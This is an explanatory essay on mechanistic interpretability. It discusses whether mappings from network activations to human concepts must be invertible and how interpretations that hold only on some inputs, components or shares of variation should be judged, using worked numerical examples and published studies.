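# Must interpretations of neural network components be reversible, and how should partial ones be judged?

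## What interpreting a component means, and the ways an interpretation can be reversed

A neural network is a computer program that uses layers of arithmetic to turn numbers representing a text or an image into other numbers, such as a score for every word that might come next. People design the training procedure, but nobody specifies what the trained layers should compute. Interpretability is the study of what networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers a network computes between input and output, and the weights that produce them.

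Interpreting part of a neural network means matching its internal states with concepts a person understands. For example, one quantity might be high when a sentence is negative, and another might record whose name came first. Must such a match be reversible, so that someone who knows the concept can recover the network's state? And how should we judge a match that holds for only some inputs, covers only some parts of the network, or accounts for only some of what the network does? "Reversible" and "partial" each have several meanings, and an interpretation can be reversible or partial in one sense but not in another.

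### Activations, components, features and circuits

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A language model computes one such list at each layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In a large model, the list has thousands of entries. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, so researchers talk about directions and distances among activations.

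Most language models today are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the transformer as a set of components that share one channel, the *residual stream*. This is a running activation for each token, to which every component adds its output. *Attention heads* mainly carry information from one token position to another, while *MLP blocks* (multi-layer perceptrons, which are small neural networks) work on each position separately. Setting aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer 20 is the token's starting encoding plus the outputs of all heads and MLPs in layers 1 to 20. Because these outputs are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one of them and see how the model's output changes.

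The smallest component is the *neuron*, a single number in one of these lists. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, contrary to the assumption in some early work that each neuron stands for one concept. They respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated, so researchers moved to studying *features*. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure among the activations, often a direction, that predicts a concept and also affects the behaviour connected with it. They caution that finding a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request does not show that the direction is the only place where the model represents refusal.

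Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's activations to the memory of a running program. Someone reverse engineering a compiled program sees memory without variable names, and has to work out where each variable begins and ends before asking what it means. Someone analyzing a network has the same task, but the variables may lie along directions that combine several entries of the activation vector rather than in single entries. Olah admits that "feature" is hard to define. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then a "car and cat" detector is as good a feature as a car detector, and he thinks a definition should distinguish them.

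A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. Some researchers look for a circuit that reproduces a capability over a dataset of prompts, while others trace how the network reached its answer to one prompt.

### An interpretation as a map

An *interpretation map* is a function that takes an activation, or part of one, and returns the value of a concept, such as "positive", "negative" or the name of a city. The concepts must be ones that a particular person understands. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) treat interpretability as communication between a machine and a specific person, and note that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to the patient.

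A map that attaches labels is not much of an interpretation unless the labels also fit what the network goes on to do. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) expresses this requirement as agreement between two routes. In its toy case, an unknown function receives two features of a picture of a digit, both 0, and returns 1. One route runs the function and translates the result as "even: yes". The other translates the features first, as "not a one, not red", and a person works out the parity from them, also arriving at "even: yes". If the two routes agree on every input, the function is interpretable to that person under that translation. The definition does not require anyone to be able to translate backwards.

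### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose a layer has only two entries, and that for some input the activation is

h = (3, 1).

The two entries, 3 and 1, can be replaced by their sum, s = 3 + 1 = 4, and their difference, d = 3 − 1 = 2. This change of coordinates loses no information, since the first entry is always (s + d)/2 and the second is always (s − d)/2. Suppose the concept of interest is the sign of the sum, which represents the sentiment of a sentence. Since the sum is 4, the interpretation map returns "positive".

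A second input gives the activation (−2, 0), with sum −2 and difference −2. To give the first activation the second one's sum while keeping it otherwise the same, we replace s = 4 with s = −2, keep d = 2, and convert back. The first entry becomes (−2 + 2)/2 = 0 and the second becomes (−2 − 2)/2 = −2, so the new activation is (0, −2). Its sum is now negative, and its difference is still 2.

The sign of the sum is not enough to recover the vector. The vector (3, 1) has a positive sum, but so do (5, −1), (0.1, 0) and infinitely many others. So the interpretation combines a reversible change of coordinates with a concept, "positive", that is not reversible.

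The meaning of "otherwise the same" depends on what the edit holds fixed. The sum and the second entry also form a reversible pair of coordinates. Setting the first activation's sum to −2 while keeping its second entry at 1 gives (−3, 1) rather than (0, −2). Both edits set the sum to the same value, and the sum does not determine what else to hold fixed.

### Four things "reversible" can mean

In the strict sense, a map is reversible if it has an inverse function. It has this *strict inverse* if it sends no two states to the same value and reaches every value, so any state can be recovered exactly from its value. For example, the map from a pair of numbers, such as (3, 1), to their sum and difference has a strict inverse. Maps that keep only the sign of the sum, or that reduce a continuum of activations to a handful of concept values, have none.

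A weaker requirement is *write-back*: each concept value must have at least one activation that carries it. For example, we might map "positive" to (1, 1) and "negative" to (−1, −1). Going from concept to activation and back then recovers the concept exactly, but going from activation to concept and back may not recover the activation, since (3, 1) returns as (1, 1). Every map that reaches all of its values permits write-back, so the requirement is easy to meet, and it is enough for putting a network into *some* state that counts as negative. However, the standard state erases the difference between the two entries, which the network may use for another purpose. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) mentions an option of this kind in a footnote, where the reverse map yields a canonical implementation consistent with the explanation but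 does not recover the details the explanation left out.

*Approximate reconstruction* means rebuilding an activation so that it is close to the original on the data that actually occur. Suppose the network only ever produces (3, 1) and (−2, 0). Then the sign of the sum identifies the activation perfectly, even though the sign has no inverse over all possible activations. If (5, −1) is added to the data, the best guess for "positive", in squared error, becomes the average of two states, (4, 0), which misses each of them by 1 in both entries. Success therefore depends on the data as well as the map, but not on the wording. If the map output "Tuesday" for positive and "Wednesday" for negative, a reconstructor trained on those words would do exactly as well. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise this point against systems that describe an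 activation in English and rebuild it from the description. They argue that a successful rebuild shows that the text holds enough information to identify the activation, but not whether the text contains anything true about what the activation does.

Another kind of interpretation, used in the worked example, is an *invertible change of coordinates followed by a many-to-one readout*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use this form in *Causal Abstraction* to match networks to algorithms. They distinguish a bijective translation, which keeps every detail, from an abstraction, which is "lossy". In their example of a bijective translation, a small network stores two binary inputs in two internal numbers, but rotated by 20 degrees, so that neither number is readable by itself. Rotating back by 20 degrees recovers the inputs without losing any information.

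The loss comes afterwards, and they divide it into three operations. Marginalisation ignores some variables. A variable merge combines several variables into one. A value merge treats different values of a variable as the same. In the worked example, ignoring the difference is a marginalisation, and reducing the sum to its sign is a value merge.

Losing information in this way doesn't necessarily make the result inaccurate. Another example from Geiger and colleagues is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers x and y. It computes x − y and y − x (each set to zero if negative) and x + y, adds the three, and halves the total. For 5 and 3, the internal numbers are 2, 0 and 8, and half of their total is 5. Geiger and colleagues reduce this to an algorithm with one internal yes-or-no variable, whether x is at least y, which outputs x if yes and y if no. Nobody can recover the internal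 2 from the "yes", but the algorithm still describes the network exactly at its own level of detail.

### Why a perfect inverse is cheap

Reversibility alone can't make an interpretation good, because the best interpretation of an activation would then be the activation itself. The identity map, which sends (3, 1) to (3, 1), can be reversed exactly but explains nothing. The same is true of rotating the activation by an arbitrary angle or scrambling it with a secret but reversible code. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define an interpretation as an abstraction of a circuit that reproduces the circuit's output within some error. They acknowledge that this definition makes every circuit an interpretation of itself, which they call the trivial interpretation and describe as "not very useful".

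Geiger and colleagues also point out that, in an obvious sense, people already know everything about how a network works, because they can read all of its weights and activations, but they still lack understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which grades explanations by a list of virtues, counts the network's own computational graph as a valid explanation that is causal and falsifiable but fails on simplicity.

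At the opposite extreme, Gauderis and colleagues observe that describing a component as "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial, because the phrase fits every component. Sun and Toneva place interpretations between the two extremes using a measure they call *interpretive compression*. They consider all the ways of filling in the network's computations that a given interpretation would still fit, and measure the distance between the two that are furthest apart. When the circuit serves as its own interpretation, under a single fixed matching, it fits only itself and the distance is zero. When the interpretation specifies only that something turns inputs into outputs, and any matching is allowed, every circuit for the task fits and the distance is at its maximum. A useful interpretation has to leave out some detail, and reversibility alone does not determine which.

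Copying is also a practical worry for methods scored by reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld explain that designers of autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their own input through an internal code) restrict the code because copying would otherwise be trivial. Requiring the code to be ordinary English does not always restrict it tightly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a version whose descriptions quoted on average 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text word for word. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system, on a scale where 0 equals always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Raw text can therefore account for much of a reconstruction score without any interpretation, although the researchers' other evaluations showed no sign that copying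 was yet a major problem.

### Interchange interventions and faithfulness

Researchers mostly use experiments to distinguish a good interpretation from one that is reversible but empty. Geiger and colleagues define an *interchange intervention* as running the network on a base input, replacing part of its internal state with the value that part takes on a different input, called the source, and observing the output. Researchers then make the corresponding replacement in the proposed algorithm and check whether its output agrees with the network's. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of replacements for which the outputs agree. If the base and source are always the same input, the replacements change nothing, and IIA measures only how often the network and the algorithm ordinarily give the same output.

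The swap of sums above was a "distributed" intervention of this kind, in which one changes coordinates, exchanges one coordinate, and changes back. This requires inverting the coordinate change but not the readout, because the new sum comes from a real activation, (−2, 0), rather than from the word "negative".

To see what the test adds, suppose the proposed algorithm is "answer yes if the sum is positive", while the network in fact answers yes whenever the first entry is above −1. On (3, 1) both say yes. On (−2, 0) both say no. Someone who only compared outputs would find nothing wrong. But on the swapped state (0, −2) the algorithm predicts no and the network answers yes, and the interpretation fails. (One might complain that the network never produces (0, −2) on a real input. That is a fair complaint, and it means that a report of success or failure should say which interventions it covers.)

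*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's own steps. The "positive sum" algorithm was behaviourally faithful on the two original inputs but not explanatorily faithful, because it got the inner step wrong.

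Either version comes in degrees, and the degree depends on the test. Gauderis and colleagues require that a reader be able to rebuild each explained component from its explanation to within a tolerance, and the interpreter chooses both the measure of error and the data. To calculate a degree, Geiger and colleagues likewise need a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions and a summary statistic. One of their small examples amounts to comparing the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. The two differ by 10 when the addition carries and are otherwise equal, so the average error is 4.5 if all digits are equally likely. If the inputs are restricted to pairs that never carry, the same rule has an error of zero.

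### Three ways of being partial

An interpretation can be partial *in its inputs*. Barbiero and colleagues call a function partially interpretable when their two routes agree on only a subset of inputs, so they regard interpretability as a matter of degree. Researchers can rarely check every input, since even a picture of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. They test a sample instead, which establishes a *domain of validity*, the inputs and interventions on which the interpretation has been shown to hold. The rule about last digits is exact on sums without a carry, and people need to know that this is its domain to use it safely.

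An interpretation can also be partial in the components it covers. Gauderis and colleagues note that interpretations in practice may not account for every component of a model, so they make the mapping partial. Geiger and colleagues put the low-level variables that match nothing in the algorithm into a separate "forgotten" group. Forgetting a variable is harmless if the behaviour does not depend on it, which researchers must check by experiment. Barez and colleagues describe the typical case, in which a researcher finds an MLP block that retrieves facts about Paris and shows that it has a causal effect, but does not find the other pathways that contribute. It is then hard to tell whether the block suffices for the behaviour or is one of several mechanisms.

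An interpretation can also be partial *in the share it explains*. It then covers every input and every component of interest but leaves a remainder unexplained. The remainder may be a gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's, or variation in the activations that a reconstruction fails to capture. Some methods add the unexplained part back as an unlabelled *error term*, so the rebuilt activation can match the original perfectly however little of it anyone understands.

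These can occur together, and a single score tends not to distinguish them. The English-description systems that Šekrst and Geld discuss each read one layer of a model, about two-thirds of the way through, and recover roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in its activations. They are partial both in components, because they don't read the other layers, and in the share of variation explained. The score is an average over an evaluation set, so it also doesn't show which inputs the descriptions can be trusted on.

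## Translating between network variables and human concepts without loss

The best argument for reversibility is that it guards against omissions. When a tool describes a network's activations in human concepts and reports which concepts mattered for a decision, the decision may have depended on something the description left out. Marconato and colleagues argue that an invertible map from the network's representation to the concepts is "a solid basis for faithfulness". With such a map, anyone can restate a claim about concepts as a claim about activations, and any relation between the activations and the prediction as a relation between the concepts and the prediction. They add in a footnote that the restated version may no longer be simple or understandable, although it still contains all the information.

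### Invertibility and alignment

In their set-up, a person and a neural network observe the same world. Underlying factors, such as the biology of a ripening apple, produce an observation, such as a photograph. The network turns the photograph into activations, and the person turns it into concepts, such as "red". The person's concepts need not match the underlying factors. Most people know nothing about the biology, and a colour-blind person may not distinguish wavelengths that helped produce the picture. An explainer extracts a set of named concepts from the activations.

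Faithfulness is how well the extracted concepts reflect the activations, while *alignment* is how well they match the person's own concepts, which requires each name to mean the same thing in the explanation as it does to the person. Either can hold without the other. An explainer might report colour and shape as a person sees them when the network used neither, or it might preserve every detail of the activations under misleading names.

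Marconato and colleagues describe alignment as a game of transferring names, in which a person turns one knob for each concept and watches how the extracted variables change. In the simplest version, alignment holds if each variable responds to only one knob and keeps moving in one direction as that knob is turned up. A variable that gives temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit passes. A variable that depends only on temperature but scrambles the order of its values fails, even if a lookup table could unscramble it. Concepts that belong together, such as the two coordinates of a position, may mix if the mixture is invertible and a person can anticipate its behaviour. Rotating the coordinates is usually fine, but some other invertible transformations of the plane may be too hard for anyone to follow.

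### A reversible code with a label that is right half the time

A small example shows how much invertibility and alignment can differ. It uses four short reviews: "bad", "good", "not bad" and "not good". A records whether the review contains "not", and B records whether the adjective is "good". Suppose a layer stores two variables, m1 = A and m2 = A XOR B, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 otherwise.

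| Review | A | B | m1 = A | m2 = A XOR B | Does m2 equal B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| "good" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| "not bad" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no, reversed |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no, reversed |

The pair (m1, m2) is different in every row, so the code is invertible, with A = m1 and B = m1 XOR m2. If a researcher labels m2 "B", meaning that the adjective is "good", the label is right when A = 0 and reversed when A = 1. The label will be right 90% of the time and seem reliable if 90% of the test reviews lack the word "not", but it will do no better than chance if half of them contain it.

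So a whole code can be reversible while the label of one component holds only on part of the inputs. Reversibility is a property of the pair, whereas the label is a claim about m2 alone, and its domain of validity is the reviews without "not". (In this case a better label exists. "The review is positive" fits m2 in all four rows.)

The label "contains 'not'" is right for m1 in every row, but editing m1 alone can change more than the label describes. The review "bad" is stored as (0, 0). Setting m1 to 1 while holding m2 fixed gives (1, 0), which decodes to "not good", so the edit inserts "not" and also changes the adjective. Getting "not bad" requires changing both variables. The name-transfer game would reveal this problem, because m2 moves along with m1 when the person turns the "not" knob and leaves the adjective alone. Since m2 also responds to the adjective knob, it fails the test of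 alignment.

Invertibility is weak evidence that each variable can be labeled with a single concept. There are 24 ways to assign the four combinations of A and B to the four values of (m1, m2) without losing information, but each variable records a single concept or its opposite in only 8 of them. With three binary concepts and three binary variables, this is true of only 48 of the 40,320 possible assignments.

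This is also why Marconato and colleagues warn that learning how activations relate to concepts may take many labelled examples. If the relation between the activations and *ℓ* binary concepts is invertible but otherwise arbitrary, learning it may take up to 2^*ℓ* examples, or about a million for 20 concepts, because each combination of concepts could be stored in its own unrelated way. The labels also have to reflect the concepts of the person who will read the explanation. If the activations are already aligned with the concepts, the number of examples grows only in proportion to *ℓ*, since changing each concept once is enough to find its variable.

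The larger figure is a worst case. Someone who knew that a code for 20 concepts used only XORs and negations could work it out from 21 well-chosen examples. But researchers rarely know the form of the code in advance, so a learned invertible map depends on assumptions about which codes are plausible.

### Invertible translators for image models

Computer-vision researchers had already built translators of this kind. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, required a bijective map so that changing a concept would correctly change the original activation. They split a trained network at a hidden layer and inserted an invertible network, T, which turns the activation into blocks of numbers whose total length equals the activation's. Each block stands for a chosen concept, such as the colour of a digit, except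 one, which holds whatever those concepts miss. To edit a concept, they apply T, change that concept's block, apply the inverse of T, and run the rest of the original network.

T is exactly invertible because each of its layers can be undone. Suppose the activation is (3, 1). One layer leaves the 1 unchanged and feeds it to a small network, which returns a scale of 2 and a shift of 5. The layer then replaces the 3 with 3 × 2 + 5 = 11. To go back from (11, 1), the inverse feeds the 1 to the same small network, gets 2 and 5 again, and computes (11 − 5)/2 = 3. This doesn't require inverting the small network, so that network can be arbitrarily complicated. Later layers change the half that this layer left unchanged. *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same construction to a network that encodes sentences, and computes each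 scale as an exponential, which is never zero, so the division is always possible.

The translator is invertible, but the network may still discard information between the image and the hidden layer, and no translation of the activation can restore it. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) uses invertible networks to study this earlier loss by recovering the image variations to which a representation is insensitive.

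Esser and colleagues trained T on pairs of images that shared a concept, to make that concept's block similar across each pair and the other blocks unrelated. They tested the result by swapping blocks between images. In a network that reconstructs pictures of animals, replacing the block for animal type changed the species but kept the direction of the animal's gaze.

They also tested a classifier of coloured handwritten digits that was about 97% accurate. Their method assigned 22 of the hidden layer's 64 numbers to the digit, 11 to colour and the remaining 31 to the leftover block. Random changes to the colour block, mapped back into the classifier, barely affected its answers, while changes to the digit block often altered them. An invertible translation of this layer has to keep both concepts, so invertibility alone doesn't show which one the classifier uses. The interventions, which used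 the inverse as a tool, show that it relies on the digit and hardly at all on the colour.

The translation lost no numerical information, but the labels were less reliable. On photographs of faces, Esser and colleagues computed a "beard" direction by averaging the difference between images with and without beards. Moving along this direction changed the person's apparent gender in three of the four examples they show. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data. An exact inverse cannot correct such an edit, because it carries the whole change, including gender, back into the activation. Their system also scored well on the realism of newly generated images, but that is not evidence that the label "beard" is right.

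Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, use "invertible" in a weaker sense. They objected to an earlier method that turned activations into concepts but offered no way back, so that nobody could tell how much the explanation had lost. Their method approximates an activation as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a score. In matrix form,

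V = SP + U,

where V holds the activations, P the directions, S the scores and U the leftover. Going back means computing SP, which omits U.

If an activation consists of two numbers and the only concept direction is (2, 1), the best score for the activation (3, 1) is 1.4. Multiplying the direction by that score gives a rebuilt activation of (2.8, 1.4), which differs from the original by (0.2, −0.4). The activation (2.6, 1.8) also has a best score of 1.4, so it rebuilds to the same point. The map is therefore not strictly invertible, and the method reconstructs activations only approximately.

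Rebuilding the activations provides a way to measure the loss. Zhang and colleagues fed the rebuilt activations into the rest of the image classifier, counted how often its predicted label stayed the same, and measured how much its output scores changed. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2–5%. They compared three ways of choosing directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, non-negative matrix factorization allows no negative values in the scores or directions, and clustering assigns each activation to a single group. PCA preserved the predictions best, and clustering was worst.

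They then asked people to look at an image with one concept highlighted and to choose the matching concept from five candidates, each shown as a set of example images. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the results exclude anyone who scored below that. These are the average shares of correct choices:

| Network and images | Non-negative factorization | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
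| ResNet-50, everyday objects | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, everyday objects | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The method that best recovered the network's predictions was the hardest for people to use, which is fairly direct evidence that a translation can have a better inverse but less clear concepts. The study doesn't directly test the larger translations, because its explainers had 10 concepts per class rather than 30 or more. Recognizing that two image patches belong together is also easier than knowing what a concept does in the network.

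### What recent concept-based work asks for

The concept-based methods of 2025 and 2026 discussed below tend to require less than an exact inverse of a whole layer. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) still requires approximate reconstruction. It starts with scores for named concepts from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, and adjusts them so that the concepts reproduce the classifier's activations. This makes the explanation depend on the classifier rather than on CLIP's interpretation of the image. But the adjustment could also move a concept away from the meaning of its name, and checking reconstruction alone would not detect that.

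*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) looks for a minimal set of concepts that is enough to preserve the prediction, rather than to recover the activation, and shows the user where those concepts appear in the image. In the review example, if a network answers "positive" exactly when m2 = 1, then m2 is enough by itself, even though m1 can't be rebuilt from it. The method's definition of a concept does not require that a human be able to interpret it, so here too a set of concepts can be sufficient without being meaningful to a person.

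Many researchers train a network around named concepts instead of translating an existing one. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts such as "whiskers" and "tail" from an image, and then predicts "cat" from the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains how a user can correct such a model. If a radiologist tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, the model replaces its representation of "bone spurs" with one that yields the right score. It typically finds the replacement by inverting the function that computes the score, if that function has an inverse. This is write-back for one concept at a time, and it doesn't require recovering the X-ray, or all of the model's internal state, from the concepts.

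### Concepts that nobody has named

A more basic objection to lossless translation is that people may lack the words for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that machines and humans divide up the world differently. Their example is move 37 by AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues say that people have yet to understand whatever general concept lay behind it. They grant that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in existing words, but think such a description would be too cumbersome to reason with, so they propose coining new words. In a study of AlphaZero, a chess system, researchers extracted concepts that were new to humans and taught them to four top grandmasters, so a concept that has no name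 today may get one later.

Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that completeness is the right goal, because useful words leave out detail. We would rarely need a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one particular table. They also point out that biologists have mapped all the neural connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map has not given them a meaningful understanding of it.

A defender of reversibility can reply that not every variable needs a name, because the translation remains exact when unnamed variables are kept alongside the named ones, as in the leftover block of Esser and colleagues. Some concept bottleneck models use a similar arrangement to improve accuracy. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that the chosen concepts limit how well a bottleneck model can predict, so some models add a side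 channel that passes extra information to the final step. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that lists of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a model cannot reliably recognize reptiles if its list omits "scales". Researchers now test for this problem directly, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) evaluates its models on versions of datasets with incomplete concepts.

Under this reply, the translation still has an inverse, but it may not explain the network. In the earlier network that answers "positive" exactly when m2 = 1, suppose we label m1 "contains 'not'" and leave m2 unnamed. The translation is exactly reversible and its one label is right on every input, yet m1 does not affect the answer.

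If a model has no channel for unnamed information, it may encode that information in a named concept where it doesn't belong. Researchers call this *leakage*. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model improves its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Accuracy on the task doesn't reveal the problem. To detect it, the paper takes the concepts that should be least related to the answer and compares how well their true values and the model's values predict that answer. If the model's values do much better, they contain information besides the concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes methods that add unnamed concepts to reduce leakage into the named ones.

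Espinosa Zarlenga counts information in a side channel as leakage too, but thinks some leakage is benign. He judges leakage by whether the model still responds properly when people supply correct concept values, and he recommends training the model to predict well when all the named concepts have been corrected. He answers the complaint that users can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from its concepts by saying that this is unavoidable with any incomplete list of concepts, whether or not the model leaks. That seems too broad, because if a model's final step receives only the true-or-false values of the named concepts, those values determine its prediction, even if the prediction is poor. With a side channel, two images with the same values for the named concepts can get different predictions, and those concepts cannot explain the difference.

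## Matching a network to an algorithm: why a reversible map is not enough

A translation can preserve every number in a layer without showing which concepts the network uses. *Causal abstraction* is a stricter method. It matches the network's internal states to the variables of a whole algorithm, and it requires the match to hold when researchers change those states and run the rest of the network. Researchers still need an invertible map to write their changes back into the network, but such a map can be so flexible that almost any network passes the test for almost any algorithm.

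### The network, the algorithm and the two routes

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a network small enough to check by hand. In a slightly adapted version, the input is four bits, with the first two forming one pair and the last two another. The correct answer is yes if the bits match in both pairs or in neither, so it is yes for 0011 and no for 0010.

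The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. LEFT records whether the first two bits are equal, and RIGHT records whether the last two are. The algorithm outputs yes if LEFT and RIGHT have the same value.

The network does the same task with arithmetic. Its first layer computes the four differences x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, and replaces any negative number with zero. The first two entries are (0, 0) if the first two bits are equal, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if they are not. The last two entries work the same way for the other pair. If p is the sum of the first two entries and q is the sum of the last two, the second layer computes p − q, q − p, p and q, again replacing negatives with zero. The output is |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), or zero if that is negative, and an output of zero means yes. If both pairs are unequal, p and q are both 1, so the formula gives −1.98 and the output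 is 0. If only one pair is unequal, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no.

To match the two, we first choose an *alignment map*, which changes the coordinates of each layer. Here the original coordinates already work, so we leave them unchanged. We then divide the coordinates into non-overlapping blocks. The first two entries of layer one go to LEFT, the last two go to RIGHT, and the four entries of layer two go into a leftover block that matches nothing in the algorithm. Finally, we give each variable's block a *readout*, which turns the block's numbers into the variable's value. The readout for LEFT returns "equal" if the two entries are the same and "unequal" if they differ. A readout must be surjective, meaning every value of the variable comes from at least one setting of the block. Otherwise the algorithm would have states that correspond to nothing in the network.

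Now take 0010 as the base input and 1000 as the source. One route intervenes first and translates afterwards. The source puts (1, 0) in the LEFT block, and copying this into the run on the base makes p and q both 1, so the output changes from 0.01 to 0, or yes. The other route translates first. The intervention becomes "set LEFT to unequal", and since RIGHT is already unequal, the algorithm also answers yes. Causal abstraction requires the two routes to agree:

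τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Run computes all the values, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. If the equation holds for every permitted intervention, the algorithm describes the network exactly at its own level of detail. Researchers usually permit only interventions that insert values the network produces on some input, or could produce after other such insertions.

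The theory includes an alignment map because most networks do not keep their variables in separate entries. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows what goes wrong without one, using the network from the first section that stores two binary inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs yes if its two internal numbers add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. On the input (0, 1) the internal numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. If we copy the first number from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1), the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs no. The matching swap in the algorithm gives it two 1s, so it outputs yes. If we instead rotate both states back by 20 degrees before the swap and forward again afterwards, the internal numbers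 become 0.60 and 1.28, and the network also outputs yes. The algorithm described the network correctly, and the first test failed because it swapped numbers in the wrong coordinates.

### Which part has to be invertible

As with the swap of sums in the first section, the alignment map must be invertible so that we can return the edited activation to the network, but the readout doesn't have to be. In the four-bit network, the readout maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to "unequal", and the swap works without our having to recover the numbers from that label.

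Starting from the word does pose a problem, because one word can correspond to several block settings. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, call the set of block settings that share a readout a *fiber*. The fiber of "unequal" contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). The algorithm does not distinguish them, so carrying out "set LEFT to unequal" requires an extra rule for choosing one. Zaghw and colleagues choose the setting closest to the block's current value, and point out that this rule uses information the algorithm does not contain. In the four-bit network, the rule leaves a tie when the current value is (0, 0), since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far from it. The tie is harmless because later layers use only the sum. When a match is only approximate, though, two settings with the same readout may have different effects.

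They tested the nearest-setting rule on small autoencoders trained on artificial data. Each block held one concept and one nuisance quantity that the readout ignored. They edited a concept in one model, transferred the edit to four independently trained models, and compared each output with the correct one. The normalized squared error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing unedited data. The test conditions were favourable, because they fitted the readouts using labelled examples from a known generator and excluded six other models that reconstructed the data too poorly.

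Their main theorem says that every match built on a set of blocks survives if we scramble the numbers inside a block in any invertible way, or move coordinates around while keeping track of which block they belong to. Any other invertible change breaks at least one possible match, although a particular match may survive. Their example of a harmful change replaces (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂), much like the code for reviews in the previous section. This loses no information, but x₁ no longer has a block to itself, so setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the second coordinate into the first instead of setting one coordinate to a fixed value.

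### Searching for the right coordinates

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues' method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns one. The researcher freezes the network and chooses an algorithm, a layer and a size for each block. DAS then swaps blocks of the rotated coordinates between inputs and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. It checks only these final answers and doesn't learn readouts for the intermediate variables.

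They tested it on a larger version of the four-bit task, called *hierarchical equality*. The input is four objects, each represented by a vector of random numbers. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and no for (A, B, C, C). They trained a three-layer network until it answered perfectly, even for objects that were not in the training data. They then compared three algorithms that solve the task. The first computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the results. The second computes only whether the first pair is equal and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores the first object and does all the computation in the final step.

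A swap can distinguish the last algorithm from the other two. Suppose the base is (A, B, C, C), for which the answer is no, and the source is (D, D, E, F). If we replace the base's value for "first pair equal" with the source's, both pairs count as equal and the answer should become yes. If the algorithm's only variable is the first object, the swap gives (D, B, C, C), and the answer should still be no.

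These are the interchange intervention accuracies (IIA) for a network with 16 entries per layer and 8 coordinates for each variable. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
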